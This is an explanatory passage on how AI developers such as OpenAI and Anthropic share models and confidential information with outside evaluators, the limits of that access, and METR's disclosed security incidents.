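By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for production. When it considers it necessary for the evaluation, it provides more, such as a helpful-only model or non-public documents, under strict security conditions. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biology could compare versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought. The weakness is that OpenAI decides what access is necessary, although an evaluator may not know what it needs until it sees something odd in the first results.

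Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This required large-scale computing, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the experiment. OpenAI changed the final training process in response to their criticism, and recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, but the reviewers could only judge the runs that OpenAI showed them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) likewise presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, suited to some situations and not others.

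Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators more and let them publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share. This is reasonable for a description of how to defeat a safeguard, which would be dangerous to publish. It is less satisfactory when the secret evidence concerns how fast the company is automating its own research, because governments and the public need that evidence to decide whether the company should slow down.

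Developers also have to consider whether an evaluator can protect what it receives. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.
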